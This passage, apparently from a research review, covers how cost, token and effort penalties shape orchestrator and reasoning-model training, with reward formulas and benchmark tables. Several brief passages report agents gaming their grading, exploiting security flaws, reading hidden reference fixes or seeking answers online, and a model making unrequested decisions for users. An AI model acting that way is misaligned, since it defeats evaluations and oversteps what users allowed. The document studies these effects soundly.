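| 15%; 80% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 15%; 35% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The agent now abstains where it would have guessed with less than a 30% chance of success. In the last row, it also abstains instead of making a worthwhile search with an expected reward of 0.25. A tool charge and a reward for abstaining can therefore together make an agent give up early.

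Searching becomes more attractive again if the agent can tell whether the search worked. Suppose a search finds a clear answer 35% of the time and nothing useful otherwise. An agent that answers when the search succeeds and says "I don't know" when it fails earns 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.30 − 0.10, or about 0.45, compared with 0.30 for abstaining at once. Such an agent has a reason to search first and report honestly what it found.

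*BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only when no rollout in the group is correct, to keep the model from giving up too easily. It also turns this reward off at times, depending on how often the model already abstains and how varied its rollouts are. A drawback is that one lucky guess removes the reward for every rollout in the group that answered "I don't know."

A reward for abstaining would not change the decision in the first example at the higher charge. With a 55% chance of answering correctly from memory and a charge of 0.30 per search, guessing earns 0.55 on average and searching earns 0.50. Deducting one point for a wrong answer would change the decision. Guessing would then earn 0.10 on average, abstaining 0 and searching 0.30. The break-even charge for a search would double from 0.25 to 0.50, because a search that prevents a mistake would raise the reward by two points instead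 of one.

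## What do orchestrators learn when delegation costs money?

An orchestrator can pay for better reasoning as well as for missing facts. It can answer a question itself, call a search engine, run code, pass the question to a larger model, or start several subagents (models that each work on part of the task). These options vary widely in price, so the orchestrator has to learn which questions are worth the more expensive ones. In tests by Su and colleagues, Qwen3-8B cost 0.2 cents per question when it answered alone, and GPT-5 with search and code cost 30 cents.

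### Putting success, money and time on one scale

Su and colleagues' method, ToolOrchestra, records each rollout's success, cost, time and number of calls to each tool. It rescales each of these numbers from 0 to 1 across the rollouts on the same task. The cheapest rollout gets a 1 for cost, the fastest gets a 1 for time, and the one that called a tool most often gets a 1 for that tool. If a rollout solves the task, its reward is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights between 0 and 1 that represent what the user wants. Otherwise, its reward is 0.

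The table shows four made-up rollouts, with a weight of 1 on success, 0.5 on cost and 0.5 on time.

| Rollout | Answer | Cost | Minutes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | right | $0.02 | 4 | 1.93 | +1.01 |
| Small model and search | right | $0.10 | 6 | 1.73 | +0.75 |
| Several calls to GPT-5 | right | $0.30 | 20 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Small model only | wrong | $0.01 | 2 | 0 | −1.54 |

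The GPT-5 rollout is correct, but training makes it slightly less likely because cheaper rollouts also succeeded. If it had been the only one to succeed, its advantage would have been +1.73. Training with this reward therefore makes the orchestrator less likely to call the expensive model where cheap ones are good enough, and more likely to call it where they fail.

The weights on tools express preferences less well. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a user with confidential files wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else, including accuracy, cost and time. Since no weight can be negative, calling an outside model doesn't lower a successful rollout's reward, and making unnecessary local searches raises it.

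Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, use a simpler reward to train a model that either answers a question or sends it to one of twelve others:

reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

Success is 1 or 0, and K is a fixed bonus. This formula also deducts nothing when an attempt fails, which matters most on hard questions. Suppose K is 1, calling a small model deducts 0.02, and calling a large one deducts 0.30.

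| Chance of success, small and large model | Expected reward if only successes pay | Expected reward if failures pay too |
|---|---|---|
| 95%; 98% | 0.93; 0.69 | 0.93; 0.68 |
| 50%; 90% | 0.49; 0.63 | 0.48; 0.60 |
| 5%; 10% | 0.05; 0.07 | 0.03; −0.20 |

The two rules agree on the first two questions. On the third, charging only for success makes the large model the better choice, even though it will probably fail. Its expected deduction is only 0.03, because the deduction applies only to the one attempt in ten that succeeds. Under this rule, the large model is worth calling whenever it makes success at least 1.4 times as likely, however unlikely success is. The expected charge is lowest on tasks where the model usually fails, as with length penalties that scale with the success rate.

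### Is it better than always calling the strongest model?

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-bench. HLE has expert-level questions from many fields, and each FRAMES question draws on several Wikipedia articles. Costs and times in the table are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
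| GPT-5 alone | 23.4% | 66.3% | n/a | 6.2¢ | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, trained | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |

The trained orchestrator was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 with search and code, at less than a third of the cost. Training reduced its calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 per task to 1.6. After training, it called GPT-5-mini about as often as GPT-5, and the open model Qwen3-32B nearly as often. GPT-5 did worse as an orchestrator than when it worked alone with tools, probably because it passed so much of the work to GPT-5-mini.

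The savings depended heavily on which models were available. When Su and colleagues replaced the models with others that the orchestrator had not seen in training, its cost rose to 34.8 cents and its HLE score fell to 22.0%. It was still more accurate and cheaper than the six untrained orchestrators, but it cost only 8% less than untrained Qwen3-8B, compared with 67% less in the original test, so its skill at choosing models seems to have carried over better than its ability to keep costs down.

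Changing the prices caused less trouble. Su and colleagues varied prices during training, and when they tested the orchestrator with a price list it had not seen, its accuracy hardly changed and its cost fell by 18%, to 7.5 cents. The untrained orchestrators' costs fell by at most 9%. The trained orchestrator may have shifted towards models that had become cheaper, or it may already have been using those models more than the untrained orchestrators were.

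The results for xRouter are weaker. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at three values of λ. The table compares these routers with two single models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2025.

| System | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-5 | 85.9%; 3.37¢ | 73.3%; 4.82¢ |
| Always GPT-5-mini | 76.8%; 0.45¢ | 83.3%; 1.15¢ |
| xRouter, lowest λ | 71.2%; 0.49¢ | 76.7%; 1.05¢ |
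| xRouter, middle λ | 71.7%; 0.45¢ | 76.7%; 1.54¢ |
| xRouter, highest λ | 60.6%; 0.13¢ | 50.0%; 0.86¢ |

Qian and colleagues emphasise that the router usually reaches 80% to 90% of GPT-5's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost, and it does so on GPQA. But always calling GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the middle router on both tests and cost the same or less, so a developer with this choice of models would have done better without a router. xRouter scored 68% on a programming benchmark where GPT-5 scored 18%, but such a low score for GPT-5 suggests a fault in the test set-up.

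A higher λ didn't reliably lower spending either. On MATH-500, the average cost fell from 0.33 cents at the lowest λ to 0.22 at the middle one, then rose to 0.29 at the highest. Qian and colleagues suspect that an extreme charge hurts accuracy, and that training then makes up for it in unpredictable ways. The differences could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Charging individual decisions

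ToolOrchestra and xRouter give each rollout a single score, so training treats wasteful and clever calls within it alike. Two systems from 2026 try to penalize the decision that caused the expense.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns each subtask to another model. During training, the software returns to one of these decisions, samples several alternatives, runs each to the end and compares the tokens used from that point on. If four alternative plans use 3,000, 5,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens, their cost scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The count includes every model the orchestrator called, and tokens from the more expensive model count double. It leaves out the orchestrator's own tokens, so the length of its planning doesn't directly affect the score.

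This score applies to failures as well as successes, but it has a tenth of the weight of the success score. Liu and colleagues standardise the two scores separately before adding them. When every alternative succeeds, the push towards the cheapest one therefore keeps its weight of 0.1, whereas λ cancelled out in the earlier examples.

A training run without the cost score gives the clearest evidence of how a charge affects delegation. The table shows accuracy and average weighted tokens.

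| Training | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cost score | 52.3%; 6,200 | 66.5%; 3,300 | 14.2%; 10,400 |
| Without it | 50.6%; 11,300 | 65.1%; 5,700 | 13.5%; 12,900 |

Without the charge, the orchestrator used 24% to 82% more tokens and was slightly less accurate. Its instructions were already to assign the cheapest adequate model to each step, so it learned something from the reward beyond what was in the instructions.

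The orchestrator also learned to divide its calls differently depending on the task. The cheaper model's share rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In training, however, both models were Qwen2.5-7B and differed only in how much text they could handle at once, 2,048 tokens or 4,096. The orchestrator was therefore learning when to pay for the higher limit, at a price Liu and colleagues chose.

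In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5-7B orchestrator nine commercial models to choose from. A right answer earns a reward between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost, while a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 for having a properly formatted plan. The charge is small enough that the most expensive route is worth taking if it raises the chance of success from 80% to more than about 90%.

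Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 61.3% to 77.0% and cut the cost per question from 17 cents to 10. Almost all of the saving came from the last change to the method, which assigned credit to each turn separately. The previous version was nearly as accurate, at 76.0%, but still cost 17 cents per question. In this case, identifying which turns were wasteful seems to have reduced spending more than charging for them did.

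Cui and colleagues also report that always calling Claude Opus scored 74.3% at $5.58 per question, while their best orchestrator scored 75.5% on the same average. The accuracy comparison is encouraging, but the Opus cost is hard to believe. They list 1,847 tokens per question, which implies a price of about $3,000 per million tokens, far above normal commercial prices. Either the token count leaves out most of what they paid for or the cost is wrong.

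The earlier systems did much worse in these tests. ToolOrchestra averaged 45.7% and xRouter 54.7%. ToolOrchestra solved 68% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a demanding test of software repair, but only 10% on GAIA, so the set-up may have suited it badly. Still, it scored far below its original results, which is a reason not to expect a trained orchestrator to work equally well with any set of tools.

### Delegating everything, or nothing

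Untrained orchestrators tend either to send most of the work to a stronger model or to keep it within their own model family. Su and colleagues told Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 HLE questions. Qwen3-8B passed 73% to GPT-5, while GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT models mostly answered questions themselves, even when told to delegate those they were unsure about. The untrained Qwen routers sent more than three quarters of their calls to GPT-5.

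Training with a charge usually, but not always, produced a mixture. Qian and colleagues could not get Qwen3-4B to delegate properly because it kept reasoning at length instead of calling another model, which they attribute to its earlier training. Even their successful routers settled into reading the question, choosing a model and returning an answer. They never learned to switch models partway or refine an answer across several models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but they had also disabled simultaneous and chained calls to save money, which would have ruled out some of these strategies.

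A charge can also fail to stop an orchestrator from overspending on famous models. Cui and colleagues hid the names of the nine models during training and shuffled their labels for every task. When the orchestrator could see the names, the cost rose from 16 to 82 cents per question, while accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area. Their cost measure may have contributed, because it compares each rollout's cost with that of recent rollouts. If all rollouts become five times as expensive, the scale rises too, and the average deduction stays about the same.

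Orchestrators that can start subagents may stop using them. Kimi Team (2026) calls this "serial collapse" in *Kimi K2.5* and designed its reward to prevent it.

### Counting only the longest chain

Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, can divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used fixed, earlier versions of the model as subagents. The reward has three parts:

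reward = quality of the result + a × bonus for starting subagents + b × share of subtasks finished

The first bonus keeps the orchestrator from doing everything itself. Alone, it would also encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which the second bonus is meant to discourage. Both weights, a and b, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

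The orchestrator also works within a limit on *critical steps*. Each stage of the task adds the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, and the steps of only the slowest subagent. If a task has ten independent parts that take 20 steps each, ten subagents working in parallel add 20 critical steps, while one subagent doing all ten parts adds 200.

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
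| One agent does everything | 200 | 200 |
| Ten subagents, one for each part | 201 | 21 |
| Forty subagents, four for each part | 801 | 21 |
| Ten subagents, one of which takes 60 steps | 241 | 61 |

Going from ten subagents to forty quadruples the work but leaves the number of critical steps unchanged, so measuring critical steps gives the orchestrator a reason to start the extra subagents even if they catch only one mistake in a thousand. ToolOrchestra would have charged for all forty because it adds up dollars as well as time, and the token count in *E3-ORCH* would also have risen about fourfold.

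In practice, extra subagents slightly increase the number of critical steps, because run lengths vary and the slowest of a large group tends to be slower than the slowest of a small one. If each subagent takes between 10 and 30 steps at random, the slowest of ten takes about 28 on average and the slowest of a hundred about 30. Going from ten to a hundred therefore increases the total work tenfold and the critical steps by about 6%. The orchestrator also has to make sense of more results, which could make its answer worse.

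*Kimi K2.5* mostly supports this reading. It says that extra subtasks bring "little benefit" under the measure if they don't shorten the longest branch, not that they are penalized. It also describes the aim as reducing the time to an answer, and the method did that. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

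The orchestrator used more parallel work as training went on, as we would expect if extra subagents carried almost no penalty. But the bonus for starting subagents also encouraged parallel work, as did the training tasks, which Moonshot designed to be hard to finish one step at a time. A better test would be whether the orchestrator still starts surplus subagents once both bonuses have reached zero.

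The swarms have also become larger. Moonshot's reported maximums rose from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6 (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). If the subagents all ran at once and shared the steps equally, each would take about 15 steps with K2.5 and 13 with K2.6. The critical-step measure would then count slightly fewer steps for the larger swarm.

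Zhang also looked for methods that explicitly train an orchestrator to decide when to stop, and found none among 84 works collected up to May 2026. In *E3-ORCH*, which came later, the orchestrator can choose to stop before each new goal by declaring the task solved.

### Using more when more is available

An orchestrator that can call GPT-5 or start a hundred subagents is learning when to use more capacity than it has by itself. No other common form of training comes as close to teaching a model to acquire resources. The evidence suggests that these orchestrators acquire extra capacity when it helps, and that charging for it changes how often they do so.

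Orchestrators respond differently when more models become available. When Qian and colleagues added five models to xRouter's list, the router chose stronger and more expensive ones, so its spending rose and its accuracy generally improved or held steady. When Liu and colleagues added a larger and more expensive model, their orchestrator became more accurate while using about the same number of weighted tokens. Neither result shows a general tendency to avoid available models, which would have left the new ones unused even where they helped.

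These experiments provide much less evidence about acquisition in the strict sense. The developers listed every model and tool in advance and allowed the orchestrator to use all of them, but it could not add others. It also kept nothing from its subagents for the next task. During training, it therefore never had to choose whether to obtain a resource it had not been given or do without it.

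## What have developers disclosed about training for efficiency?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models trained for experiments. Companies that sell much larger models differ in how much they publish about their rewards. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each published a formula that lowers the reward for long rollouts. An effort setting is weaker evidence of a penalty, because a developer can build such a setting without subtracting anything from the reward.

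### DeepSeek's price for reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1 with no length penalty below the hard cap, but by 2026 it was using such penalties. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with three modes: one that answers without reasoning first, one called Think High, and one called Think Max that reasons as far as it can. DeepSeek trained specialist models for the different modes, each with its own length penalty and its own context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). The paper gives no formula for these penalties and no figure for the tokens they saved. Think Max also begins with an instruction that permits "no shortcuts" and asks the model to write out every alternative it rejects, so the penalty, the context window and the instruction all affect how long it reasons.

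DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialist models into the model it released. In this final stage, called *distillation*, the new model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each next token. This stage doesn't reward right answers or penalize length, so the released model learns how long its responses should be by imitating models that were penalized for length. A model could become brief this way without learning to weigh tokens against success.

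A later model has a single adjustable price, and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) the company gives the formula. The prompt states an effort level, b, between 1 and 100, and each rollout loses

penalty = min(C, k × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length)

k = k₀ × e^(−(b − lowest b) ÷ τ)

C is the maximum penalty for a rollout. The penalty rate k is k₀ at the lowest effort level used in training and falls as the requested effort rises, and τ controls how quickly it falls.

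DeepSeek justifies the exponential by arguing that extra tokens have declining value. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose training uses effort levels 25, 50, 75 and 100, τ is 25, and the penalty at effort 25 is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that the model answers correctly with probability 1 − 0.8e^(−L/4) after L thousand tokens. It maximizes its expected reward by reasoning until the expected gain from extra tokens no longer exceeds their penalty.

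| Effort | Price per 1,000 tokens | Best length | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.050 | 5,500 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.018 | 9,500 | 93% |
| 75 | 0.007 | 13,500 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 17,500 | 99% |

Each step up in the effort setting divides the per-token penalty by about 2.7 and lengthens the output by 4,000 tokens. The accuracy gained per step shrinks from about 13 points to about two. The penalty never reaches zero, so even at maximum effort the model loses a little reward for each token.

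On long tasks, an agent told to save effort would be the first to reach the maximum deduction, after which it could keep reasoning with no further deduction. If C were 0.5 in this example, a rollout at effort 25 would reach the maximum after 10,000 tokens, while one at effort 100 would reach it after about 200,000. The formula also counts only reasoning tokens and leaves out tool calls and the text that tools return.

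DeepSeek compares each rollout only with others on the same prompt at the same effort level, subtracting their mean reward. It does not mention dividing by the standard deviation. When Arora and Zanette tried that division, accuracy fell sharply.

Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a command line. Output became roughly 2.5 times as long. Most of the gain was already present at levels 60 to 80, and the last step to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little benefit. The public service offers levels 50, 75 and 100 under the names low, high and max. These figures show how much accuracy a user loses by asking for less reasoning. To measure how the charge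 itself affects accuracy, developers would need to train a second model without it.

Training can also favour short answers unintentionally. DeepSeek generates rollouts continuously and updates the model whenever enough have finished, so the early batches contain mostly short rollouts, which finish first. The company discards some of these short rollouts to keep the model from learning to write too little.

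In work it describes as preliminary, DeepSeek penalizes teams of agents separately. The reward combines success, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. To measure delay, DeepSeek works out which steps had to wait for others, converts their tokens into time at fixed rates, adds the time spent on tools, and takes the total for the longest chain of dependent steps. As with the critical steps in Moonshot's swarm, a surplus agent that finishes early adds almost nothing to this measure. Given eight hours per task, teams produced a nearly complete program in 30.0% of attempts on a filtered version of the ProgramBench test, compared with 20.4% for a single agent with the same time limit. However, a team can do far more computation in that time.

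### Moonshot's on-and-off limit

Moonshot has trained for shorter reasoning since Kimi k1.5, whose reward scored each rollout by where its length fell between the shortest and longest in its group. *Kimi K2.5* cites the company's work on k1.5 and Kimi K2 as evidence that setting a token budget for each problem makes reasoning more concise. It also reports that models trained under rigid budgets often kept their reasoning short on hard problems even when more tokens were available, a side effect it calls length-overfitting.

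The remedy, named Toggle, alternates between two phases of training. In the unrestricted phase, a right answer earns full reward at any length up to the maximum. In the budget-limited phase,

reward = correctness, if accuracy on the problem is below a threshold or the rollout is within budget; otherwise 0

Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, and it then stays fixed. Suppose a problem's budget is 8,000 tokens and the accuracy threshold is 70%. In the budget-limited phase, a correct answer of 9,000 tokens gets no reward if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but full reward if the model solves it 50% of the time. In the unrestricted phase, the answer gets full reward in both cases.

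Toggle sets a limit on length, so a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns no more than one of 8,000. The pressure to shorten stops once all correct answers fit the budget, whereas the k1.5 reward always favours the shortest. Long answers still earn full reward in every other phase, so the model keeps some practice in reasoning at length. Toggle's accuracy threshold resembles the lazy penalty that Yuan and colleagues tested on logic puzzles, since both apply only once the model is doing well.

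Toggle cut the output tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, by 25% to 30%, with what Moonshot calls a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with a slight loss of accuracy.

That saving was for the older model. Moonshot says K2.5's reward included a term for controlling the token budget, and it publishes token counts for seven benchmarks. Across them, K2.5 averaged about 24,000 tokens per answer, 16% fewer than K2 Thinking's average of about 28,700. K2.5 scored higher on all seven, though it used slightly more tokens on GPQA Diamond. The two models differ in many ways besides the budget term, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

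For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, most of the detail here comes from secondary sources. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as a penalty on rollouts that exceed a token budget for each problem. In agent tasks, the count includes both the reasoning and the arguments of tool calls (the text the model writes into a call, such as a search query or a program). The penalty therefore covers more than DeepSeek's formula, but it still excludes the resources used to run the tools. According to a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, and distilled them into one. This is close to what DeepSeek did with V4.

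*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), an outside study, found that K3 used far fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessors. On a small set of coding tasks that K3 completed every time, its median was 55 reasoning tokens, compared with 351 and 195 for two K2-generation models. Prompts that asked for several approaches or for deep thought multiplied K3's reasoning by about 15, which suggests that the model hasn't lost the ability to write more. The budget penalty may have reduced how much K3 reasons without such prompts, but K3 is also a larger and newer model, and the test can't separate these causes.

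### Effort settings at other companies

An effort setting is a product feature and is weak evidence of how a model was trained. For K3, Kimi's *use reasoning effort* page for programmers lists low, high and max, with max as the default. A reader could not tell from this page alone whether Moonshot had penalized the model for using tokens during training.

Developers produce such a setting in several ways. According to Sun and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a per-token penalty and a continuous effort value, much like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses a thinking budget, a hard cap that software enforces during use by interrupting the reasoning. A developer could add this cap to a model that was never penalized for length in training. Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and found that such a cap lowers accuracy when it cuts the reasoning short.

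Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort words in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. This doesn't establish that the training penalized the model for using more tokens. OpenAI could have rewarded short answers when the prompt asked for low effort, but it could also have trained the model to imitate short and long examples labeled with different effort words.

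The evidence on the commercial models describes the products rather than their training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both have effort settings. Sun and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, report that effort also affects how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls. Training that penalized tokens, tool calls, or neither could have produced this behavior.

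Token counts can be misleading evidence of how a model was trained, as two of Google's Gemini models show. In Moonshot's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 14,000 tokens per answer, far fewer than K2.5, and scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks. Google could have achieved this with a length penalty, better data or a model that needs less reasoning. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game between models, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and reached the token limit before finishing its visible answer. Raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. At medium effort, it beat the two other models in the test, which ran at high effort. Training with no charge for tokens could produce this high-effort behavior, but so could training with a very small one.

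None of these disclosures shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google subtracts a penalty for compute, tokens or tool calls from the reward when training its current models. Any of them could use a length penalty without disclosing it.

| Model | Resource counted | Charge during training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Length | Different length penalty for each mode | Developer's report, without a formula |
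| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reasoning tokens | Price that falls as effort rises, up to a maximum deduction | Developer's report, with formula |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, team mode | Time along the longest chain | Penalty for delay | Developer's report |
| Kimi K2.5 | Tokens | Limit for each problem, applied in alternate phases | Developer's report, with formula; saving measured on K2 Thinking |
| Kimi K3 | Reasoning and tool-call arguments | Penalty for exceeding a budget | Summary by Sun and colleagues |
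| Inkling | Tokens | Price linked to an effort value | Summary by Sun and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | Unknown | Unknown; trained to follow effort words | Summary by Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning tokens, at the time of use | Unknown | Summary by Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown | Unknown | Product settings and outside tests |

### What users get for more effort

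Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different effort settings, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, three versions of GPT-5.6 and a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used mathematics and science questions and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but tasks that didn't need the extra effort also cost more. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. In a more typical case, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such a task on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. We would expect a much smaller increase if training had taught the model to use tokens only where they help. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget the model fits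 to the task.

Nearly half of that increase came from input tokens. The agent called the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7, and on each call the model processed the growing record of the work. A charge on reasoning tokens alone, like DeepSeek's, would not cover these input tokens.

Switching reasoning off can make an agent more expensive. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A charge that counts only reasoning or only calls could also lead an agent to use less of one and much more of the other.

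Models sometimes fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. These reversals are weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, because each agent task ran only once per setting, and in a smaller study with four runs per task, reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

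Effort settings also change how an agent works. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's later history, including the human programmers' fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. The agent still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, but the restrictions blocked those attempts. Its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. At higher effort, an agent apparently uses some of the extra work to look for answers outside the task's materials. Without knowing how OpenAI trained the effort settings, we can't say whether a smaller penalty on tokens was responsible.

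Sun and colleagues compare effort to services such as repairs, where the buyer sees the result but can't tell how much of the work was necessary. Asking the model to choose its own effort level from the task description did no better overall than choosing at random. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest after a failed check worked better. The median saving across models was 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the version of SWE-Bench Pro without the project history. Accuracy also rose, which is less surprising because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which many users don't have.

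### The reasons developers give

DeepSeek introduces its effort formula by noting that output tokens help determine the cost of serving a model. Moonshot says K2.5's budget term is meant "to optimize resource consumption". Neither company presents its charge as a safety measure.

DeepSeek treats misbehaviour as a separate problem from efficiency. While training V4.1-Flash, it often saw agents trying to game their grading or accidentally crashing their environments, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws. It responded by restricting what each agent could access on its machine and over the network. It also scores a rollout as failed if the environment crashes. This changes the reward because of the damage, not the amount of computation used.

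In its launch post for K3, Moonshot also lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation, meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or something minor goes wrong (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot attributes this to an emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training and recommends writing explicit limits into the model's instructions. If Sun and colleagues describe the training correctly, K3 still tended to do more than users had asked after losing reward for going over budget on reasoning and tool-call arguments. The launch post doesn't compare K3 with a version trained without that penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty changed how often the model overstepped.

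## What else changes in a model trained to be brief?

A model can shorten a right answer by using fewer words for each step, leaving out checks, choosing a quicker method, or doing less of what the user asked. A length penalty rewards all of these as long as the final answer is right. Figures for length and accuracy don't show which of these a model has done, so a few researchers have looked at what penalised models write and how they handle tasks outside their training.

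### Fewer checks and second thoughts

Arora and Zanette searched their 7B model's answers to MATH500 for words that signal checking ("verify"), backtracking ("wait") and trying another approach ("alternatively"). The table gives the average number of these words per answer.

| Model | Checks | Backtracking | Other approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6.3 |
| α = 0.05 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
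| α = 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| α = 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

Some of this decline is automatic, because shorter responses contain less of everything. But the rates also fell. Based on the average lengths given earlier for the same benchmark, checks fell from about 1.1 per 1,000 tokens to 0.7 at α = 0.4, and backtracking fell from about 4.7 to 3.7. *ConPress* (2026), which shortens reasoning by a different method, reports a similar change. Per 100 words, exploration and verification fell substantially, while planning stayed about the same. Its method also removed more of the text after the model had reached its solution than of the text before.

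### A wider search for side effects

In early 2026, two researchers ran a short project to look for other side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, using the pair's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers. They also trained comparison models without the penalty. The main runs lasted 100 steps with α up to 0.4. At its most compressed, Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as it had before.

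Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold steady, but each version of the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once. The original model scored about 65%, and with 30 attempts, chance alone would typically move a score at that level by nine points.

The researchers also found why backtracking became rarer during this training. Among right answers to the same problem, the longest usually had more "wait"s per token than the shortest. The penalty favours the shortest answer, so it also favours traits common in short answers, including less backtracking, even though no part of the reward measures them.

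### Skimming a text for spelling mistakes

In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original Qwen3-4B gave the right count in 94% of attempts, by reciting the text word by word and checking each word. After training at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, the model checked the text a paragraph at a time, missed the error and answered zero.

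In about 100 attempts per model, there were 16 failures instead of 6, and about eight of the 16 came from skimming. The change of method could therefore explain most of the drop.

Training seems to have changed the model's method as well as its wording. If it had affected only the wording, we would expect the model to keep reciting the text and cut the remarks around it, which would save little because the text itself is about 2,500 tokens long. Instead, the model went paragraph by paragraph, which avoids most of that length. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, before it had written much that it could trim. When the prompt asked it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it could still use the careful method but no longer chose it as reliably.

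The researchers infer that the model anticipates how long each method will take, but a simpler explanation may be enough. When a rollout reaches a short, correct answer, training reinforces all of it, including the opening. The model could learn to prefer openings that lead to such answers without estimating any lengths.

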